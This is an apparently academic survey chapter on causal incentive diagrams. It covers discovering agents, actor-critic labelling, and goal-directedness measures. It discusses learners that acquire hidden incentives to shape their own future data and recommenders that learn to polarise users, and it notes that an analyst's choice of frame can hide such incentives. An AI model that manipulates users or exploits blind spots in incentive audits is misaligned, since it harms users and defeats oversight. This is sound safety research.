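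An analyst who assumes that later posts will be neutral would conclude that the system never polarises anyone. In a soluble diagram, if the system acts optimally throughout, the right assumption is that it follows the best rule for each later decision, found by working backwards from the last one. This doesn't work in an insoluble diagram. If the system sees nothing before its second post, the best second post depends on the first. At $\gamma=1$, two neutral posts yield 1 and two polarising posts yield 1.2, but changing only one of the neutral posts yields less than 1. A system that improves one decision at a time could therefore stay with the neutral posts forever, while one that plans both together would choose the polarising ones.

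Fixing the rule for a later decision also turns that decision's observations into causes. If a survey answer affects only which post the system shows next, fixing the rule for choosing that post creates a path from the first post through the survey answer to later clicks. The system can then have an incentive to choose the first post to influence the survey answer.

### Folding a repeated bandit into one round

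Modelers often draw a system that has learned over many rounds as if it faced one decision and knew the odds. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* derives such a diagram for a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an arm $X$ and receives a reward $U$. Kenton and colleagues start from a mechanised causal graph, which gives each variable an extra node for the rule that sets it. Here $\tilde{X}$ stands for the algorithm's policy and $\tilde{U}$ for the payout odds of the arms.

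With two rounds, the graph has arrows from the first arm and the first reward to the second policy $\tilde{X}^2$, because the algorithm learns from experience. The derivation then takes two steps:

1. Marginalise the first arm and the first reward. The payout odds $\tilde{U}^1$ used to affect the second policy by way of the first reward, and now have a direct arrow to it.
2. Merge the two policy nodes into $\tilde{X}$ and the two payout nodes into $\tilde{U}$. Observing the merged policy means observing the second one, and setting it means setting both.

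Only one arm, one reward and an arrow from the payout odds to the policy remain. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying decisions then labels the arm a decision and the reward a utility.

The order of the steps matters. Merging first would create a cycle, because a path runs from the first policy to the second through the first arm, which is outside the merged group. The merged node also keeps only the later value, unlike merges in which a node holds the values of all its members. Keeping only the later value is reasonable if the payout odds stay the same and the algorithm has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues interpret a policy node as what one would observe over many rounds after learning has converged, and note that strict precision would need infinitely many rounds. The folded diagram leaves out, for example, exploration, in which an algorithm tries an arm mainly to learn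 about it.

The derivation also assumes that the first arm doesn't affect the second reward, which is false if a post changes the user's opinion. If we add an arrow from $X^1$ to $U^2$ and repeat the steps, removing $X^1$ leaves an arrow from the first policy to the second reward, so after the merge the policy node points directly at the reward. Kenton and colleagues require every ordinary variable to have exactly one rule node among its parents. The reward here has two, so their algorithm would stop with an error. The extra arrow means that the reward in a single round depends on the policy as well as on that round's action.

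### Learners that look beyond one step

That dependence can defeat an attempt to build a short-sighted system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can improve their future performance by changing their own future data. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. They test whether a one-step objective hides the incentive to influence later rounds, as it is meant to.

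In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 0.5 more reward now, whatever it did before. Cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so it is the better choice only if the discount factor exceeds 1/2. The researchers set the factor to 0, so an agent that optimises its specified objective should always defect. In a supervised version, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round.

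Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, perturbing the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated in the dilemma and made the distorted predictions in the supervised test, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed.

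One explanation is that the selection step uses results from a longer period than each learner does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer learning algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards over an interval. With this algorithm, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which a longer horizon can't explain.

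Their other explanation is a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to find itself in the better row of the table. This is the arrow from policy to reward in the folded diagram. For an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ in every round, the expected reward in a single round is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

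which is highest when it always cooperates. If the decision is the action, given the situation, defecting is better. If the decision is the policy, cooperating is better, even though both are scored on one round's reward. Selection among learners compares policies.

This can happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, using a discount factor of 0 and a random action 10% of the time. Since the agent usually repeats its last action, its estimate for "cooperate" comes mostly from rounds that follow cooperation, and its estimate for "defect" mostly from rounds that follow defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

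They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic and affects whether that type of user comes back. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners made accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. It caused less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the effect. Because the simulation assumes that articles change users' interests, it is evidence about how the training method affects drift, not about real users.

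The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that invests in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the two simple tests, this brought behaviour close to that seen in ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and one-step intervals. It did not work well in the news simulation.

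A discount factor of zero in the code therefore doesn't justify a one-step diagram. The diagram also has to include whatever selects among learners, and the data that each learner's past behaviour has shaped. The same caveat applies to the theorem about MONA, which shows which incentives the one-step objective creates, assuming that training optimises that objective and nothing else.

### How long a step lasts

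*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the world may run in continuous time, but argues that dividing it into fine enough steps should make little difference. Coarse steps can make a large difference. Suppose the modeler of the two-step recommender makes each step a day that contains both posts, and the system maximises only the current day's clicks. Two polarising posts yield 1.2 clicks and two neutral ones yield 1, so the system polarises its users even though it is meant to be short-sighted. MONA's guarantee has the same limit, because it doesn't cover the state that the current action produces, and that state includes more when the step is longer.

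A discount factor is also specific to a step length. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two-step recommender polarises. If the modeler halves the step length but keeps $\gamma = 0.5$, the second click comes two steps after the first, its weight falls to 0.25, and the recommender chooses the neutral post. The modeler has to raise $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ for the diagram to describe the same system.

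Analysts who infer the arrows from data face a related problem when they measure less often than causes act. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016) write in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* that this can lead to significant errors about a system's causal structure. Suppose a post affects a user's mood one minute later, and that mood affects clicks one minute after that but doesn't affect the next minute's mood. A company shows a random post every minute but logs posts, mood and clicks only every two minutes, starting at minute 0. The post at minute 0 affects the click at minute 2, but the mood at minute 1 is not recorded. The mood at minute 2 comes from an unrecorded post and affects an unrecorded click. In the log, posts predict clicks, and mood is unrelated to both. A diagram based on this log would show no control incentive on mood, although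 in the full diagram every mood lies on a path from a post to a click.

Hyttinen and colleagues search for all the fine-grained structures that could have produced a given coarse one, which at least shows the analyst what can't be determined from the log. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, treat the skipped steps as hidden variables and use the same variable at a later, recorded time as a stand-in for each. They report that this recovers the whole structure without assuming a particular form for the functions. But the stand-in has to contain some information about the hidden value. In the example, mood at minute 2 contains no information about mood at minute 1, so the company would have to log every minute.

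Averaging over a period causes a different problem. If one node represents a day's opinions and another represents that day's posts, the diagram has a cycle, because opinions affect posts and posts affect opinions. The recommender diagram avoids this by using separate nodes for opinion before and after the posts. Separate nodes for morning and evening opinions are enough only if the system picks all of a day's posts from what it knows in the morning. If it reacts to users during the day, the time step has to be shorter.

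## Deciding which nodes are decisions and utilities

Every criterion for incentives takes the labels "decision" and "utility" as given. The labels seem easy to assign for a simple recommender, because its designers know that it picks posts and earns reward for clicks. They are harder to assign when a system has several learning parts, or when training rewards something other than what the code specifies. Kenton and colleagues propose to settle them by experiment. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as a plumber could, but it doesn't count as an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

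### The mouse and the cheese

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds it. The mouse finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so it chooses right.

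The ordinary graph is $D \to X \to U$. A mechanised causal graph adds a rule node for each variable: $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. If the cheese starts appearing in the left square nine times out of ten, going right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. The graph therefore has an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. If only the ice changed, so that the mouse slid the wrong way three times out of four, going left would again be better, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Both arrows run against the direction of $D \to X \to U$ because the mouse chooses its rule based on the consequences.

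An intervention on $X$ moves the mouse once, after it has settled on a rule. An intervention on $\tilde{X}$ changes the ice for many runs, so the mouse has time to adapt. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* calls these post-policy and pre-policy interventions, and points out that ordinary causal models do not need the distinction because they contain no agents that adapt. The definition of a response incentive uses post-policy interventions, whereas the search for agents uses pre-policy ones.

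### From experiments to labels

The first of Kenton and colleagues' algorithms finds the arrows. For each pair of nodes, it holds all other nodes fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. It then marks some of the arrows between rule nodes as terminal. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has cut the effects of $W$ on other variables. This means that $W$ matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
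- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has cut the effects of $V$ on other variables. This means that $V$ adapts because of what it brings about.

The second algorithm uses these marks to label variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule node, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its rule node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

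The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ passes both tests. It passes the first because $U$ has no effects to cut, and the second because a mouse whose choice didn't affect its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ fails the first test, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if finding the cheese didn't depend on its position. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance node.

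To run such a test on a recommender, one would retrain it on users who react to posts differently and see whether it picks different posts. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Elsewhere, they use it as a thought experiment.

The algorithm's labels can differ from those an analyst would infer from the code. Krueger and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero, so that analyst would label only the current reward a utility. Yet after population-based training, many agents cooperated, which lowered their current reward. They would probably have stopped cooperating in a version of the game where cooperation did not raise the next reward. If so, the algorithm would label the next reward a utility too.

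### When the labels are correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true diagram, including which decisions belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

1. Draw an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of this graph must then contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
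2. After any intervention on the rule nodes, every agent responds optimally in every situation it could face.
3. Agents choose between equally good rules in a fixed order of preference.
4. Terminal arrows enter only the rule nodes of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

To show that the algorithm finds every decision, the proof takes a path from a decision $D$ to one of the agent's utilities $U$ and makes each variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent chooses $D=1$. If the experimenter reverses the function for $U$ so that it rewards 0, the agent switches to $D=0$, which reveals an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. If the experimenter then cuts $D$ off from its effects, all choices give the same utility, and by the third assumption the agent doesn't switch without a reason, so the arrow is terminal.

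The second assumption affects which arrows exist. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* lets the modeler choose the standard of rationality. In its example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. If the worker's rule only has to do as well as possible on average, the share of lazy workers can matter, because a bad rule for lazy workers doesn't lower the average when there are none. If the rule has to be best in every situation, the share doesn't matter for any given hiring policy. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the rule node for temperament to the worker's rule node under the first standard but not under the second. Kenton and colleagues use the second standard.

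Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and describe two cases that break it. In the first, an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can only infer from the human's behaviour, and both receive the same utility. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent. In the second, Ann's choice affects Bob's payoff but not her own, while Bob's choice affects both payoffs. The algorithm labels Ann's choice and payoff as chance nodes, although Ann could gain by adopting a rule that Bob responds to. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents learn to use this kind of influence. The cooperating agents in Krueger and colleagues' work suggest that some learners benefit from the effects of their policy as well as those of their individual actions.

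A third algorithm converts a diagram into a mechanised graph. It draws an arrow from $\tilde{V}$ to $\tilde{D}$ if a new parent of $V$ would not be d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of $D$, given $D$ and its observations. An analyst can therefore use a proposed diagram to work out how the system should adapt, and compare this with how it does adapt. However, the diagram leaves out some arrows between rule nodes, which is a problem for recommenders that earn reward from a model of the user.

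### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same is true of most reinforcement learning systems. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy is frozen and generally is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

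This affects what a decision node represents in a diagram of a trained system. If users start to react differently to posts after a recommender is released, a frozen recommender keeps following its old rule. A diagram of the users' new behaviour describes what retraining would reward, but it describes the recommender's behaviour only once someone retrains it. An analyst who labels a node as a decision should therefore say whether the system includes the training.

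Langlois and Everitt modeled an agent whose actions a human can override. They drew the policy as a decision node, with an information arrow into it from the override. A reader could take that arrow to mean that the agent sees each override before acting. Kenton and colleagues later drew the individual actions as decisions and put the policy among the rule nodes. An arrow between rule nodes then shows that the policy depends on how overrides work, without suggesting that the agent sees each override before acting.

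### Three diagrams of a thermometer

Even with perfect experiments, the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. The table gives the algorithm's labels for three choices of variables. The last column shows the result of applying the criterion for an instrumental control incentive to each diagram.

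| Variables drawn | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading | Incentive on thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility | yes |
| Thermometer, correct reading | – | decision | utility | – |
| Blueprint, thermometer | decision | utility | – | yes |

When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correct reading, the blueprint is the decision, because the designer would draw a different one if people measured temperature on a different scale. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer. These results are consistent because the thermometer's rule node represents how a blueprint becomes a thermometer in the full graph, but which thermometers people end up making in the smaller one. If the graph leaves out the correct reading instead, the experiments show only that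 the designer adjusts the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the utility.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a node's type is meaningful only relative to the choice of variables, which they call a frame. Leaving a utility out of the frame makes its direct causes utilities, and leaving out a decision makes its direct effects decisions.

In a diagram with few variables, a node labeled as a utility may therefore only stand in for what the agent actually values. Someone who knows only the third diagram would think that the designer wants that kind of thermometer for its own sake, and would have no reason to expect a new blueprint when the temperature scale changes.

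The choice of variables can also hide an agent. Suppose we record only the mouse's direction and its footprints. Changing how footprints form does not change which way the mouse goes, so the algorithm finds no decision or utility. Adding the mouse's position would reveal an agent, because the mouse adapts its direction to the ice.

### The actor and the critic

The labels can also be wrong within a frame, with serious consequences for the incentive analysis. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor uses these estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues model a single step, in which the critic produces a list of estimates $Q$, one per action. The actor picks action $A$, which affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is $Y = Q(A)$, the estimate for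 the action it picked. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, so it does best when that estimate matches the reward.

Kenton and colleagues credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an objection based on this system, which he raised in a 2019 private communication. The system plainly tries to influence its state and its reward, but an analyst could conclude that it does not by drawing the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery, which seems reasonable. In the diagram they give for this reading, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from $Q$ to $W$, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive.

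The discovery algorithms show that the labels are wrong. With all other rules fixed, the critic's rule responds to changes in how actions lead to states, because these changes affect the accuracy of its estimates. The actor's rule does not respond to them directly, since the actor needs only the estimates, but it does respond to the critic's rule. Terminal arrows run from $\tilde{Y}$ to the actor's rule node and from $\tilde{W}$ to the critic's. The system therefore contains two decisions, each belonging to a different agent.

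Suppose the first action leads to a reward of 0 and the second to a reward of 1. A critic that has learned both values outputs $(0, 1)$, and the actor picks the second action. If the rewards had been swapped during training, the critic would output $(1, 0)$ and the actor would pick the first. For the critic, an accurate estimate of 0 is as good as an accurate estimate of 1, and the actor only picks the action with the largest estimate. Together, they form a system that picks whichever action leads to the higher reward.

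The two-agent diagram corrects the labels, but it doesn't establish whether there is an instrumental control incentive, because the criterion for one covers only a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable multi-agent concept would have to capture the joint influence of actor and critic. Checking each agent alone could miss that influence, just as checking a user's habit and anger separately can miss an incentive on the pair.

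A coarser diagram that keeps only the action, the state and the reward has a single agent and gives the expected answer. With the critic removed, the influence that passed through it reaches the actor directly, so the actor's rule now responds to $\tilde{S}$ and $\tilde{R}$. The algorithm labels the action a decision and the reward a utility, and the path $A \to S \to R$ gives both the state and the reward an instrumental control incentive. Kenton and colleagues regard the two-agent diagram and the coarser one as accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

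### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this relativity from node labels to agency itself. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these properties depends on a commitment the observer must make independently, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

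One can draw the boundary between a system and its environment in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the environment. Similarly, for a learning algorithm with a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers. In the actor-critic case, the boundary could enclose the actor, the critic or both. Work by Nan Jiang shows that where one draws the boundary can change even the optimal policy.

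A system is the source of its actions only if it does more than pass on a push from outside. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. The mouse with its footprints is such a case, though whether that choice of variables is plausible depends on what the observer wants to know.

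The third property, having a goal, is the hardest to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A utility function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so researchers who infer goals from behaviour need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out the trivial ones. This argument is strongest when the observer can only watch, because interventions narrow down the candidates, as Abel and colleagues mention. The stuck thermostat would not change its setting if the consequences changed, so it would not have a goal under Kenton and colleagues' test, unless the goal belonged to its makers.

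Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but its mapping from situations to actions never changes. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system adapts only if this mapping changes in response to changes in the consequences of its actions. The definition doesn't specify whether the mapping may change through retraining or redesign.

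Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical and say that it still needs a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possible criterion they mention comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we should describe a system as having goals when this helps to predict what it does.

Calling the choice of frame arbitrary is the weakest part of their argument. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a speed camera's reading is still meaningful because we know which frame it uses and how to convert the reading to another. The thermometer example includes a partial conversion rule for how the labels change when a variable is removed. Its diagrams also agree wherever they can be compared, since the thermometer has an instrumental control incentive in both diagrams where it isn't the decision, and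 the question doesn't arise in the third. The mistaken actor-critic diagram, by contrast, is wrong in its own frame, as experiments on its variables would show.

Incentive verdicts can therefore be meaningful even though they depend on the frame, but stating the frame is not enough. A company that wanted a reassuring result could choose variables as uninformative as the footprints and truthfully report that it found no agent among them. That finding means little without an argument that the missing variables don't matter to the system.

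An analyst who simplifies a diagram should keep the decision and utility nodes, but which nodes count as decisions and utilities depends on which variables the diagram includes. It is therefore safer to start with more variables than the final diagram needs, label them by experiment, and then remove some. The analyst then knows when a utility node is only a stand-in for a variable that was removed.

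### Measuring goal-directedness toward chosen variables

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. Since real systems are imperfect, they do not compare behaviour only with the optimal policy. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, and they use whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

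$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid Pa^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over these maximally random policies and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The second term is what one would get by guessing blindly.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a blind guess, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, whether it helps or hurts the mouse. The score depends only on behaviour, so a frozen policy can score high even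 though it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

If the utility function is unknown, one can choose a set of target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction.

The result depends heavily on the choice of targets. Suppose the mouse always goes toward the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. A utility function of the mouse's position alone can't depend on where the cheese is, so it can predict the mouse's direction no better than chance.

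| Target variables | Score |
|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 |
| The mouse's position | 0 |
| The mouse's position and the cheese's position | 0.69 |

The mouse's position still has an instrumental control incentive because the mouse gets the cheese only by being in the right place. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent may want a variable between its decision and its goal to take different values in different circumstances, in which case it need not appear goal-directed toward that variable. They prove that this can't happen if the variables in between d-separate the decision from the goal, because the system then scores at least as high for those variables as for the goal. Similarly, when an analyst leaves out the correct reading, the thermometer gets its label instead.

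Granularity also affects the score. If the mouse could go in four directions and always took the only one that leads to the cheese, it would score $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the analyst recorded the same behaviour as "toward" or "away", the score would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A coarse target variable can reduce the score to zero. For example, if the target variable records only whether users' opinions are left or right, a recommender whose posts never change that scores zero, even if the posts affect users' anger.

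At the other extreme, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They interpret the score as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

One of their experiments tested the measure on goals of different widths. In a small grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The policy's score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies would do well by accident. But when they searched over a flexible class of utility functions, the score stayed high, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest rewarded squares and so appears strongly directed at those alone. The search therefore finds a narrower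 goal than the one the agent was optimising.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a general form of this problem against such measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, and conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They do not cite Abel and colleagues, but they reach a similar position.

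Some of their other objections are weaker. In one example, a mouse near a black hole falls in whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as any other. They argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on the formalisation. But if all moves have the same utility, the maximally random policy predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so the score is zero however the mouse behaves. The score can be positive only if the analyst chooses other targets, such as the mouse's path.

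Their objection about several agents is more serious. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's rule, and a model with one agent in an otherwise random environment leaves out this dependence. Game models can represent it, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues hope that looking inside a neural network might one day reveal which variables it is goal-directed toward, so that the analyst would not have to guess. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical. They trained up to 1,000 linear classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained further classifiers to infer the task from the weights. These did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is limited evidence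 about larger systems, since the networks were tiny and the classifiers trained to infer the task used only raw weights.

As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, a later method by Everitt, Garbacea and others separates goals from abilities in language models. It estimates a model's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best possible performance on a task given those abilities, and compares this with the model's performance. That would help to distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't smell it. Someone still has to specify the task, including which variables count as success.

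Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them. They propose simulating several agents in a realistic environment and observing how their behaviour develops, without first attributing goals to them. Researchers would still have to decide which parts of the environment to include and which behaviour to record.

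## One diagram that fits two different systems

Everitt and colleagues propose a way to remove a recommender's reason to change its users' opinions. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, the click predictor, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. In the new diagram, the posts still affect the influenced opinions, but predicted clicks depend only on the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. No path runs from influenced opinions to utility, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them. The graph still admits one on predicted clicks, so the recommender still has a reason to pick posts the user would like.

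This reading of the graph is correct, but Kenton and colleagues object that the same graph fits systems that behave differently, because it doesn't show how the designers obtained the click predictor.

### Three ways to fit the click predictor

The two-step recommender can illustrate the objection, with the same click probabilities as before (0.5 for a neutral post and 0.4 for a polarising one, then 0.3 and 0.8 once a polarising post has changed the user's views). Suppose that all users start out moderate, that the recommender picks both posts at once, and that the company has logs from a period when it chose every post by a coin flip. It could fit the click predictor to these logs in at least three ways:

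- **Whole series:** average the total clicks for each possible pair of posts.
- **Pooled posts:** average the clicks on all neutral posts and on all polarising posts, then add up the averages for the two posts in a series.
- **First posts:** do the same, but use only the first post that each user saw.

The table gives the predicted clicks for two neutral posts and for two polarising posts, in that order. The last two columns show what happens if polarising posts stop changing anyone's opinion and the company refits the predictor on new logs.

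| Predictor | Posts change opinions | Recommender shows | Posts don't change opinions | Recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 1.0 / 1.2 | polarising | 1.0 / 0.8 | neutral |
| Pooled posts | 0.9 / 1.0 | polarising | 1.0 / 0.8 | neutral |
| First posts | 1.0 / 0.8 | neutral | 1.0 / 0.8 | neutral |

All three systems have the same diagram, since none of the predictors takes the user's influenced opinion as an input. Yet two of the recommenders polarise their users. They do so because polarising posts change opinions, and they stop when such posts no longer change opinions.

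Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinion, and suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the company offered it individually. The pooled predictor scores posts one at a time but still gets this wrong, because half of the second posts in its logs went to users whom the first post had already polarised.

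### The arrow that the diagram leaves out

A mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for the rule that sets each variable, does distinguish the two systems. Let $\tilde{O}$ be the rule by which posts change opinions, $\tilde{U}$ the rule that computes predicted clicks, and $\tilde{D}$ the recommender's policy. If the company fits the predictor to whole series or pooled posts, a change in $\tilde{O}$ changes $\tilde{U}$, which changes $\tilde{D}$. Kenton and colleagues interpret the path $\tilde{O} \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its posts affect them.

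Their algorithms for labelling nodes return the same diagram for all three systems. The arrow from $\tilde{O}$ to $\tilde{U}$ is not terminal: the predictor would change with users' reactions even if predicted clicks had no effect on anything. Predicted clicks therefore keep the label "utility" and opinion keeps the label "chance". An ordinary diagram can't show an arrow between the rules of two such nodes, so the conversion drops it. Converting the diagram back into a mechanised graph doesn't restore the arrow, because that procedure adds arrows only into the rules of decisions.

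The arrow summarises a history that the diagram omits. During the logging period, posts changed opinions, opinions affected clicks, and the company fitted the predictor to those clicks. If we draw these variables and then marginalise them out, as in the repeated bandit, the path through them becomes a direct arrow from $\tilde{O}$ to $\tilde{U}$.

The theorem about instrumental control incentives still holds. Once the company has fitted the predictor, changing a user's opinion doesn't change the predicted clicks, so the incentive is absent in all three systems. The recommender can still have a reason to polarise, because the definition covers only influence on the current user's opinions, and the effect of posts on opinions had already reached the reward function through earlier users.

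An analyst can also show the difference without rule nodes by adding two chance nodes, one for how readily users change their views and one for the fitted predictor. The recommender in effect observes the predictor because it trains against it. With the whole-series or pooled predictor, but not the first-post predictor, a path runs from users' readiness to change, through the logs and the predictor, to the posts. Because of this path, the graph admits a response incentive on that readiness.

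### What the trust rule asks of an analyst

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no arrow enters the rule node of a chance or utility variable. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many cases, since causal modelers often assume that a system's mechanisms are independent. In the classic example, countries differ in how much of their land is high up, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

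They also say that data from a system containing agents can violate the independence assumption, because agents adapt to their surroundings. They give sociological data and data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training as likely examples, and a recommender's logs can be both.

The diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to apply the rule. For each chance or utility node, an analyst has to:

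1. Find out where its function comes from. A physical process or a formula that someone wrote down once is less suspect than a function fitted to data.
2. Trace any such data back to the variables that produced them, including variables from a logging period that the diagram leaves out.
3. Where experiments are possible, change how one variable responds to its causes, hold the other rules fixed, and see whether the function under test changes.

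The change has to last long enough to enter the data, and the predictor has to be refitted. If the analyst changes users' reactions but retrains only the policy, using the old predictor, the policy will not respond to the change, and the system will seem safe.

The check also depends on the frame. If the diagram had no node for influenced opinions, there would be no rule $\tilde{O}$ to vary, and the analyst could miss the dependence. Kenton and colleagues therefore say it should be clear how to measure and change each variable's rule, extending a familiar requirement for the variables themselves.

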